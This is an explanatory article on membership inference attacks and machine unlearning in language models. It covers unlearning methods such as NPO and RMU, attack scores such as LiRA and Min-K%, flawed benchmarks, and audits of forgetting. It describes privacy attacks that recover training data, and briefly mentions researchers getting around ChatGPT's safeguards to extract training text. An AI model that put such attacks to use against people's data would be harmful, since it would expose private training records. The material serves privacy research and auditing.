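# Membership inference attacks and machine unlearning in large language models

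## What are membership inference and machine unlearning, and why are they set against each other?

Membership inference and machine unlearning are two lines of research on what a trained model keeps of its training data. Suppose a woman describes her illness on a public forum. A company copies the forum, along with much of the rest of the web, and uses the text to train a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word or word fragment (token) of a text. She asks the company to remove her post. Deleting the stored copy is easy, but training on the post has already changed the billions of numbers, called parameters, that make up the model. So the company alters the model and tells her that the post is gone. Some months later, a stranger with a copy of the post runs it through the model to find out whether the company ever trained on it.

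The stranger is carrying out a membership inference attack, a test to guess whether a given example was in a model's training data. Examples in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members. The company attempted machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if the example had never been in its training data.

Training-data extraction is a different attack, in which the attacker tries to make the model output training text that the attacker need not already have. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most common definition of memorization in terms of extraction, as content that a model can reproduce under particular prompts. A membership test starts with a known text and returns only a yes or no on whether it was in the training data. That answer can still do harm when being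 in the collection is itself revealing, for instance if every record comes from patients of one clinic. A membership test may also succeed where extraction fails, because a model can predict a training text slightly better than it would have without training on it, yet never reproduce it.

In the European Union, the woman could base her request on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), which entitles people, on certain grounds, to have an organisation erase personal data about them "without undue delay". Whether this right extends to a model depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which is responsible for ensuring that the GDPR is applied consistently, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal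 data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set and that queries to the model would yield such data, on purpose or by accident. The Board separately says that membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios.

Later guidance may change the test. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are a draft that was open for consultation until 30 October 2026. According to the law firm Sidley's note *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft treats anonymity as relative, so the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. The 2024 opinion already leaned toward this approach for models. Under it, regulators may demand more resistance to attack from a public model than from one that only employees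 can access.

The call for papers for *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (AdvML-Frontiers, 2024), a workshop at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver on 14 December 2024, sets the two techniques against each other. It lists "membership inference attack vs. machine unlearning" as an example under privacy and security in large multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text, but does not explain the pairing. Most of the evidence concerns language models, so the discussion here focuses on them.

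The opposition rests on comparing the unlearned model with a retrained model, which is trained from scratch without the examples the developer wants to remove. Researchers call those examples the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set, and they use the retrained model as the standard for judging unlearning. For exact unlearning, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, require the unlearned model's parameters to have the same probability distribution as the retrained model's. Agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough. The definition uses distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data can produce quite different parameters, depending on the starting values and the order of the examples.

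If the company meets this standard, any result the stranger measures on the unlearned model would be exactly as likely on a model trained without the post, so he can't use it to infer whether the post was in the training data. As Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, his best attack is then to guess. He might still form a hunch from the post itself, such as from its date, but the model would add nothing to it. Membership inference is therefore both the threat that unlearning should remove and a way to check whether it has. The check is more conclusive when an attack succeeds, because a failed attack may only have been weak.

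### Why developers do not simply retrain

Retraining without the forget set gives exact unlearning by definition, but it is expensive. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, and a developer with many users would face repeated removal requests and have to fulfill each one without undue delay.

SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) is an exact unlearning method that requires less computation than retraining the whole model. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace it to work from 2021. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains one sub-model on each, and combines their predictions. When a deletion request arrives, only the sub-model whose shard held the example needs retraining. This removes the example's influence exactly, but the scheme suits large language models badly. Each shard must be large enough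 to produce a good model, and the developer must store and run many models instead of one. If the requests fall across most of the shards, the saving disappears. The developer must also choose the scheme before training, so it can't be applied to an existing model.

Most researchers working on language models therefore study approximate unlearning, which modifies the trained model in a way meant to imitate the retrained one. This takes less computation than retraining but usually comes without a guarantee. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual aims as efficiency, similarity to the retrained model, and accuracy close to that of the original. The methods below balance these aims differently.

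### Three approximate methods

**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards on the forget set. Write $p_\theta(x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to a text $x$. Ordinary training lowers the loss $-\log p_\theta(x)$, which is small when the model predicts the text well. Gradient ascent raises it, with updates of the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right],$$

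where $\eta$ is the step size. Each update makes the forget texts less probable as outputs.

The procedure has no built-in stopping point. The loss has no upper limit, and an update can be about as large for a text that is already very improbable as for one the model still predicts well. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the outcome catastrophic collapse. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer profiles of 200 invented authors. When they removed 1% of these profiles, the unlearned model resembled the retrained one most closely at the sixth update and then deteriorated drastically. Its general ability also collapsed, and its answers became gibberish. Stopping early helps, but they found no discernible pattern in when to stop.

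Unlearning can also damage a model in a simpler way, because making a whole private post improbable penalises the ordinary words that make up most of it, along with the secret. Qiu and colleagues say this is why methods that act directly on the probability of the forget texts often impair a model's general ability.

**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** adds a brake. Zhang and colleagues derived it from preference training, in which a developer shows a model pairs of better and worse answers; NPO keeps only the worse answers and uses the forget set as those. With $p_0$ for the original model before unlearning, the developer minimises

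$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\beta$ is a positive setting. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied, for each text, by a weight

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta(x)^\beta}{p_\theta(x)^\beta + p_0(x)^\beta}.$$

At the start the two models are identical and $W = 1$, so NPO begins as gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the weight drops to about 0.18 when the text is a tenth as probable as it was at the start, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent again. For a simple logistic-regression model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion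 to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

On TOFU, when the task was to forget 10% of the invented authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set produced a model that meaningfully resembled the retrained one and kept most of its general ability. When asked about the forgotten authors, this model wrote fluent sentences with wrong facts. That is roughly the desired result, since a model that had never read about these authors would also have to make up the details.

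The brake slows the drift but doesn't stop it, and much of the protection comes from the retain set. As Zhang and colleagues gave the retain set more weight, the model's general ability kept rising, but its resemblance to the retrained model first improved and then worsened. Developers have to find the right balance by trial and error, and it is hard to tell when they have found it without a retrained model for comparison.

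**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** works inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers for every token, its activations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU to disrupt these numbers on unwanted material. The developer picks a layer, draws one random direction $u$, and fixes a scale $c$. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at that layer, $h_0(x)$ for those of a frozen copy of the original model, and $\alpha$ for the weight on the retain set, the loss is

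$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2,$$

with the squared distances averaged over the tokens of each text. The first term drives the activations on forget texts towards the same meaningless point, and the second holds the activations on other texts where they were. Li and colleagues found it sufficient to update the chosen layer and the two before it. The later layers then receive input that they cannot use. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that this makes the scores for the next token more random, which lowers the model's confidence and yields wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU loses its grip in middle and later layers, where activations can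 be larger than the fixed scale $c$, and proposed a version that adjusts the scale.

Li and colleagues tested RMU on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. The accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on biosecurity and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on a broad test of academic subjects fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but within that test, accuracy dropped greatly on introductory virology and computer security, which are harmless subjects closely related to the knowledge being removed. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia, so the procedure had no way to distinguish textbook facts about viruses from dangerous ones. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the random push, which does not account for which features of the activations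 carry wanted knowledge.

Both newer methods, NPO and RMU, are still in use. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts them by where they act, NPO on the model's outputs and RMU on its hidden representations. For a membership test, it matters more how the unlearned model compares with one retrained without the woman's post. The retrained model would give her post about the same probability as a similar post by a stranger. If unlearning makes the post far less probable than that, or makes the model produce gibberish when the post comes up, the difference is a clue that the post was once in the training data.

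### What people want removed

"Unlearning" covers aims that call for different evidence. One is to erase a person's data, as in the woman's case. Another is to remove copyrighted text, such as a novel that a model can recite. Both start from particular training examples, at least in principle, so evaluators can define a forget set, compare the unlearned model with one retrained without that set, and ask whether those examples were in the training data.

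Unlearning can also target hazardous knowledge rather than particular training records. For biosecurity, Li and colleagues built their forget set from relevant research papers, which served as samples of the whole field they wanted the model to forget. It didn't matter whether the model had trained on those particular papers. They judged success by whether the model could still answer questions on the subject, and a membership test on the papers would reveal little about that. Xu and colleagues note more generally that a fact or capability may come from records nobody can identify, in which case a request to remove it matches no known subset of the training data.

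The same difficulty arises in the privacy and copyright cases. People often want a model to lose everything about a person or a book, and developers usually turn such a request into a list of sample texts, as Qiu and colleagues describe. That list can miss sources. If other sites quoted the woman's post, a model retrained without the original might still repeat her story, and one retrained without a novel could still recount the plot from its reviews. An unlearned model that matched the retrained one would meet the standard for unlearning without doing what the person asked.

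## Can anyone tell whether a text was in a language model's training data?

Usually, no one can tell whether a text was in the training data if a large model processed it only once during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Detection is more likely to work for a text that appears many times in the data, for a whole collection of texts, and for fine-tuning data, the smaller dataset on which a developer trains an existing model further. Sometimes a model reproduces a text at length, which is much stronger evidence than a membership score.

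### From raw loss to LiRA

The simplest test uses the model's average loss over the tokens of the text. Training lowers this loss for members, so the stranger runs the woman's post through the model and guesses "member" if the loss is below some threshold. But some texts are easier to predict than others for reasons unrelated to training, so an unseen post full of stock phrases can have a lower loss than a member full of unusual names.

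Testers can try to correct for this with little extra computation. One method divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so the division partly offsets its low loss. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) includes this method in its comparison of attacks. Another method, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, say the lowest 20%. An unseen text is likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and training on the text would have raised those probabilities. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, point out that the accuracy of Min-K% depends on the percentage and the threshold, both of which the tester has to choose in advance.

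A more direct correction is to measure how hard the text is for models that never trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which does this with reference models. The tester trains some reference models with the text and others without it, fits a bell curve to each group's losses on the text, and checks which curve better explains the target model's loss.

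Suppose the reference models give the woman's post a mean loss of 2.0 when they trained on it and 2.3 when they did not, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. The target's loss is 2.05. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

$$\frac{(2.05-2.3)^2-(2.05-2.0)^2}{2\times 0.2^2}=\frac{0.0625-0.0025}{0.08}=0.75,$$

so the ratio is $e^{0.75}$, or about 2.1 in favour of membership. This is weak evidence. If the stranger had thought membership as likely as not, he should now put it at 68%. If he had started at 1%, he should move to about 2%.

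Researchers usually summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If every text behaved like the post in this example, the AUC would be 0.86. But anyone who wants to accuse a company needs to know the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members the test catches when it almost never flags a non-member. To wrongly flag only 1% of non-members, the stranger would have to require a loss below about 1.83. Only a fifth of members would meet that threshold, and the woman's post would not. Carlini and colleagues proposed judging attacks at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did poorly by that standard, and LiRA was ten times as powerful.

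### The date problem

Training many copies of a large language model is too expensive for most researchers. Many therefore tested cheaper attacks on models that others had released, and had to guess which texts were members. They treated texts from before the model's training cutoff, from sources such as Wikipedia, as members and later texts from the same sources as non-members. According to *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), the first two papers to do this, one by Meeus's own group, reported AUCs of up to 0.8. Researchers then evaluated at least ten new attacks in the same way.

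The flaw is that an article written in 2023 often mentions 2023, so a test could separate the two groups by dates, or by any change in topics and style, without detecting any trace of training.

Duan and colleagues measured the size of this effect by running five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a randomly chosen test set held out from training. With members and non-members from this random split, AUCs stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. The best attack on the largest model scored 0.579 on Wikipedia articles, but 0.796 when the non-members were replaced with articles created from August 2023 onward.

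In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested "blind" classifiers that used no language model and looked only at the texts, for example at which words each contained. On WikiMIA, a popular benchmark with members from before 2017 and non-members from 2023 onward, a blind classifier identified 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. The best published attack, which did query a model, identified 43.2%. Blind classifiers beat the best published attacks on all eight datasets tested.

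Meeus and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA with a similar word-counting classifier, but about 0.5, the level expected by chance, on random splits of the Pile. They also showed that the problem is hard to fix afterwards. In one dataset of old books, the members and non-members had similar publication years, but the website that hosted them had changed its boilerplate text over time. After they removed the first and last tenth of every book, the classifier still reached an AUC of 0.89, partly because the more recently released books contained fewer offensive words.

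These results discredit the evaluations, but the attacks themselves might still work. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using a cleaner design. They took a Pythia model partway through training and used the data it had already processed as members and the data still to come as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only by chance. None of six published attacks, including loss, zlib and Min-K%, did significantly better than guessing on models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

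### What the strongest attacks can do

The attacks that need little compute may fail because they are weak, or because one pass over the data leaves too little trace for any attack to find. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, distinguished between these explanations by running LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had tried. They trained more than 4,000 models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on text from C4, a public collection of web pages. Each attack used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of a fixed pool of texts, so any given text was in the training data of about half of them. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

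In the main experiment, each model made one pass over its data, and larger models got proportionally more data, at 20 tokens per parameter. The AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend by size:

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

A strong attack can identify texts used only once in training better than chance, but not by much. Repetition raises the AUC. For a 44-million-parameter model, it was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, with the same number of tokens processed each time. A 140-million-parameter model reached 0.797 after ten passes. At very low false-positive rates, however, the extra passes brought no clear gain and sometimes a loss, so the higher AUC would not have made it easier to say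 with confidence that a particular text was in the training data. Longer texts and texts from late in training tended to be easier to identify.

These results don't support extrapolation in either direction to models with hundreds of times as many parameters. When Hayes and colleagues held the dataset fixed at about 8.3 million texts, larger models were steadily more vulnerable. But training on more data per parameter could make models less vulnerable, and today's developers use a lot of data. OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on 4 trillion tokens, roughly 200 times as many as the billion-parameter model in the table. The results do suggest an upper limit on how well attacks that need less compute would work in the conditions that Hayes and colleagues tested, since LiRA was given every advantage.

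An outsider usually lacks those advantages. Someone attacking a single deployed model cannot train reference models for it, as *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes, and this rules out the strongest attacks.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested an attack under conditions closer to a real release. It targets data from OLMo 2 1B's mid-training, a separate stage of 50 billion tokens between pretraining and fine-tuning. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, randomly chose one document from each pair to insert, and reran the stage from the official recipe. The institute's released model had processed the same data in the same order without the inserted documents, so it served as a nearly perfect reference, better than any real attacker could have.

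Even with this reference model, a standard attack on documents inserted once had an AUC of 0.767 and caught 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If 100 of 10,000 candidate documents were members, the attack would flag about 4 members and 99 non-members. A more refined score with a separate threshold for each kind of document raised the share of members caught to 31.4%. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5.

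Detection was easier when a text was repeated in the training data or when many texts were tested together. For scientific papers, the attack began to catch most members at the same false-positive rate somewhere between four and eight insertions. For collections, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the training at a 5% false-alarm rate. An attacker who retrained the model from the public recipe, with the data in a different order, would need 14 pairs, and one who had only the published checkpoint from before the final stage would need 87. A publisher with a hundred articles therefore has a much better chance of detecting training than a woman with one post, provided the publisher also has comparable articles that the model did not train on.

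Fine-tuning data is easier to detect, because developers often make several passes over a small dataset. An attacker can also compare the fine-tuned model with the original, which anyone can download if it is public. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Across these tokens, they divide the total increase in the correct tokens' log-probabilities after fine-tuning by the total decrease. On GPT-2 fine-tuned with three passes over Wikipedia text, this attack detected 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best previous attack.

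The attack's success depends heavily on the method of fine-tuning. With news articles, it caught 82.6% of members when the developer updated all of GPT-2's parameters, but 1.5% when the developer used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. A clinic that fully fine-tunes a model on patient notes therefore takes a much larger risk than the pretraining results suggest.

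### What counts as a member

All of these numbers depend on sorting texts into those that were in the training data and those that were not, but for web text this distinction is often unclear. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared somewhere in the training data. For computer code, the figure was 76.9%. A model may therefore have trained on much of a "non-member" text in pieces.

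Conversely, when Duan and colleagues replaced as little as one token of a member with a random token, the attacks classified the text as a non-member, although nearly all of it had been in the training data. Suppose another site copied the woman's post and corrected a typo, and the model trained only on that copy. The developer could truthfully say that her exact text was never in the data, even though the model had trained on a description of her illness. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" for both reasons.

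Training on one text can make another more predictable even if they share no sentences. In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted became more predictable by 0.042 nats (units of log-probability) per token, because the model had trained on other papers. Inserting a paper added only about 0.023 nats to this gain. A tester who just compared the model with the reference could wrongly conclude that all of the papers were in the training data.

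### Recovered text as evidence

Training-data extraction avoids some of these difficulties. Ilić and colleagues trace the evidence to Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that GPT-2 could reproduce training text word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nasr and colleagues got around the safeguards of early versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and recovered such text. More recent work has recovered whole books.

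Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used. Starting at many points along each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. Most models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel and *1984*. Given only the first few words of the *Harry Potter* novel, it produced an almost perfect copy of the whole book.

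Ahmed and colleagues then tested commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed by model, so the figures are not a ranking. Newer models have since replaced all four. The novel was an extreme case, as most experiments across eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less.

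Long verbatim output can prove memorization because a model is so unlikely to produce it by chance. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce a particular run of 50 tokens only about 0.5% of the time, since $0.9^{50}\approx 0.005$. For ordinary prose that the model had never trained on, the probabilities per token would be far lower, and it would have almost no chance of reproducing a chapter. A low loss on a text, by contrast, can have many other causes, such as easy wording or related articles in the training data. However, verbatim output does not show where the model found the text. A model that recites a famous novel may have learned it from the book file or from copies and long quotations elsewhere.

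Failure to extract a text shows little about whether it was in the training data. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 of which were members. They found no correlation between a text's membership score and how easily the model would reproduce it. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest member. A company that checked only whether its model could recite the woman's post would therefore miss the weaker signs of membership that LiRA detects.

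### When a score could count as proof

A membership score can serve as evidence in court only if its false-positive rate is known. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can supply this rate for commercial models. It is how often the test would flag a model trained on all the same data except the disputed text. To measure it, the accuser would have to train such models, which would be enormously expensive, without knowing what else was in the training data.

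An accuser can't reliably estimate the false-positive rate for a text by testing other texts that the model certainly never trained on. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that gets a low loss in half of all training runs that exclude it, while other unseen texts never do. An accuser who checked only the other texts would measure a false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate for this text is one half. Comparing a published text with unpublished alternatives is also unreliable, because the model may have learned about the published text from other sources. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability in their pages, because the name appears so often in reviews, news and fan sites.

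Their main remedy is to plant the evidence in advance. Before publishing a page, its owner draws a meaningless string at random from a large set $\mathcal{X}$ and hides it in the page's code, where people are unlikely to read or quote it. Later, the owner ranks all the strings in $\mathcal{X}$ by their loss under the model and claims membership only if the planted one is among the $k$ lowest. A model that never trained on the string has no reason to prefer it to the others, so

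$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

With a million possible strings, requiring the string to rank among the lowest 10,000 would keep the rate to 1% without any retraining. Zhang and colleagues also endorse verbatim extraction and watermarks, which slightly bias word choice throughout a text according to a secret random key.

The bound limits false accusations, but the test may still miss text that was used in training. The OLMo results suggest that one appearance of a string may leave too weak a trace, so an owner would do better to repeat it across many pages. A developer who strips hidden code while cleaning the data would also remove the string. The test can't help the woman if her post went online without one.

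## Can a membership test show that unlearning worked?

A membership test can show that unlearning failed, but a test that finds nothing doesn't show that it worked. To see why, it helps to set the test up as a game, as Hayes and colleagues did in their 2024 paper on unlearning:

1. A company trains a model on a dataset that includes the woman's post, then unlearns a forget set that contains it.
2. A referee flips a fair coin. On heads, the referee picks a text from the forget set. On tails, the referee picks a similar text that the model never trained on.
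3. The tester receives the text and the unlearned model, and guesses how the coin landed. The tester may know how the company trained the model and how it unlearned.

Blind guessing wins half the time, and after exact unlearning nobody can do better.

The win rate of the best possible tester would measure how far the unlearning fell short. Any real tester's win rate gives only a lower limit on that shortfall. On pretraining data, attacks that need little compute, such as Min-K%, barely beat guessing even before unlearning, so their failure afterwards doesn't show that the unlearning worked.

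### A guarantee against every test

A mathematical guarantee would cover all tests at once. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, give the usual definition. Unlearning is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-close to retraining if, for every set $B$ of possible models,

$$P(\text{unlearned model in } B) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(\text{retrained model in } B) + \delta,$$

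and the same holds with the two kinds of model exchanged. Exact unlearning is the case where $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero.

Now take any test, and let $B$ be all the models on which it flags the woman's post as a former member. The probability on the left is then the test's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate, so

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\epsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta.$$

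With $\epsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0$ and a false-positive rate of 1%, no test can identify more than 2.7% of unlearned texts. Someone who initially thought there was a 1% chance that a text had been unlearned could raise that estimate to about 2.7% at most. With $\epsilon = 5$, the formula gives a limit of 148%, which doesn't constrain the test because no detection rate can exceed 100%.

Such a guarantee covers every possible set of models, so testing can't establish it. It requires a proof about the training procedure. Proofs are easiest for simple models whose loss has a single lowest point. Removing one example then moves that point only slightly, and the developer can hide the shift by adding random noise to the parameters. The loss of a large neural network has many low points, and a small change in the data can lead training to a distant one. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated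 Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, describe the problem as still open for language models. One method they tested, Langevin unlearning, has a proof that extends to complicated loss functions, but the resulting bound is too loose to use. The method also requires the developer to add noise during the original training, before anyone has asked for a removal.

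### How benchmarks score forgetting

Researchers therefore rely on benchmarks such as *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which has 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Evaluators fine-tune a model on all the pairs, then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the model can't have learned about these authors elsewhere, evaluators can produce a retrained model by repeating the fine-tuning without the removed authors. In their first tests, Maini and colleagues found no method that unlearned effectively.

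TOFU's main score for forgetting is forget quality. For each question about a removed author, the evaluator computes the ratio of the probability the model assigns to wrong answers to the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the right one. A statistical test then compares these ratios with the retrained model's. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Higher is better, up to a maximum of 1.0.

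A high p-value means only that the test detected no difference, and with few questions it can miss a large one. Removing 1% of the authors leaves 40 questions to compare. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. On 40 questions, a gap of 20 percentage points gives a p-value of about 0.4, which looks like good forgetting. On the 400 questions of the 10% task, the same gap gives a p-value of about two in ten million. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for its method on the 1% task, but that result is based on only 40 questions. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* also argues that the score depends heavily on which reference answers the evaluator chooses.

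A second benchmark, *MUSE* (2024), uses six criteria: whether the model still recites the removed text, whether it still knows the facts in it, whether membership leaks, how well the model performs on other data, and how the method copes with large requests and with repeated ones. The score for membership leakage is PrivLeak. The evaluator runs a membership test such as Min-K% on the forget set and on unseen texts, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one, and computes

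$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

If the AUC is 0.50 on the retrained model and 0.60 on the unlearned one, PrivLeak is (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.20. In Wei and colleagues' sign convention, a positive score means the model has not fully forgotten, and a negative score means it has forgotten too much. Zero is best, but a test too weak to detect membership will also produce a score near zero.

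### Forgetting too much

A negative score also indicates a leak. Suppose that models which never trained on the woman's post give it an average loss of 2.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the unlearned model gives it 3.5. An ordinary membership test treats a low loss as the sign of membership, so it would class the post as a non-member and the company would pass. But 3.5 is six standard deviations above the average for models that never trained on the post. A stranger who knows roughly what loss to expect can conclude that someone deliberately suppressed the post, and therefore that it was once in the training data. An AUC of 0.35 likewise indicates a leak, because a tester who reverses every guess gets 0.65.

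Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, make a related objection to using ordinary membership tests as audits. Such tests learn to separate members from non-members, but unlearned examples may resemble neither. The paper instead estimates what share of the forget set looks like non-members inside the model. However, this approach treats the forget set as a mixture of members and non-members, and an over-forgotten post would not fit that description either.

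Avoiding the overshoot is difficult because texts in the same forget set affect one another. Hayes and colleagues tried to unlearn 100 random strings and stop at the right moment for each. They dropped a string from the updates once its loss passed the average for models that had never trained on it. The losses of many dropped strings kept rising anyway, probably because the remaining updates lowered the probability the model assigned to random strings in general. When the procedure ended, their strongest membership test was still more than 75% accurate.

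### One rule for all examples, or one for each

That test, U-LiRA, adapts LiRA to unlearning. The reference models that were trained on an example then unlearn it, and the tester still makes a separate comparison for each example. Most earlier evaluations of unlearning applied a single rule, such as one loss threshold, to every example.

A single rule applied to every post can miss consistent differences. Suppose unlearning leaves one post with a loss of 2.0 when it should be 2.2, and another with a loss of 3.2 when it should be 3.0. Among thousands of posts with losses between 1 and 5, these shifts are hard to detect, and they cancel out on average. A tester who knows the correct loss for each post can detect both shifts.

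Hayes and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. They trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of the training set, then ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets of 200 pictures per classifier. Before unlearning, both kinds of test guessed correctly more than 78% of the time. After unlearning, the best single rule was right no more than 55% of the time against two of the methods, so they seemed to work well. SCRUB trains the model so that its outputs differ from the original model's on the forget set and match them elsewhere, while a sparsity method continues training on the retain set and pushes many parameters towards zero. U-LiRA's lead over guessing was two to three times as large as the single rule's, so where the single rule scored 54%, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%. The unlearning had removed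 much of the signal, but less than the single rule suggested. Both tests ranked the methods in a similar order, so the single rule, which takes less compute, may still help a developer choose between methods.

The gap was wider for a language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 planted ones: 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts such as a person's salary, and 100 false answers. They unlearned one planted group at a time, either by gradient ascent or by further training on the retained data. U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% on the private facts or the false answers, even when unlearning appeared to succeed under the single rule. With further training, the random strings became hard to detect after two passes, but by the tenth pass U-LiRA was as accurate as before unlearning, because the losses had risen past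 the level expected of a model never trained on those strings. This was a hard case for unlearning, since the model had trained on the planted texts 15 times and could reproduce them all. The test also used only ten reference models of each kind, which leaves some room for error.

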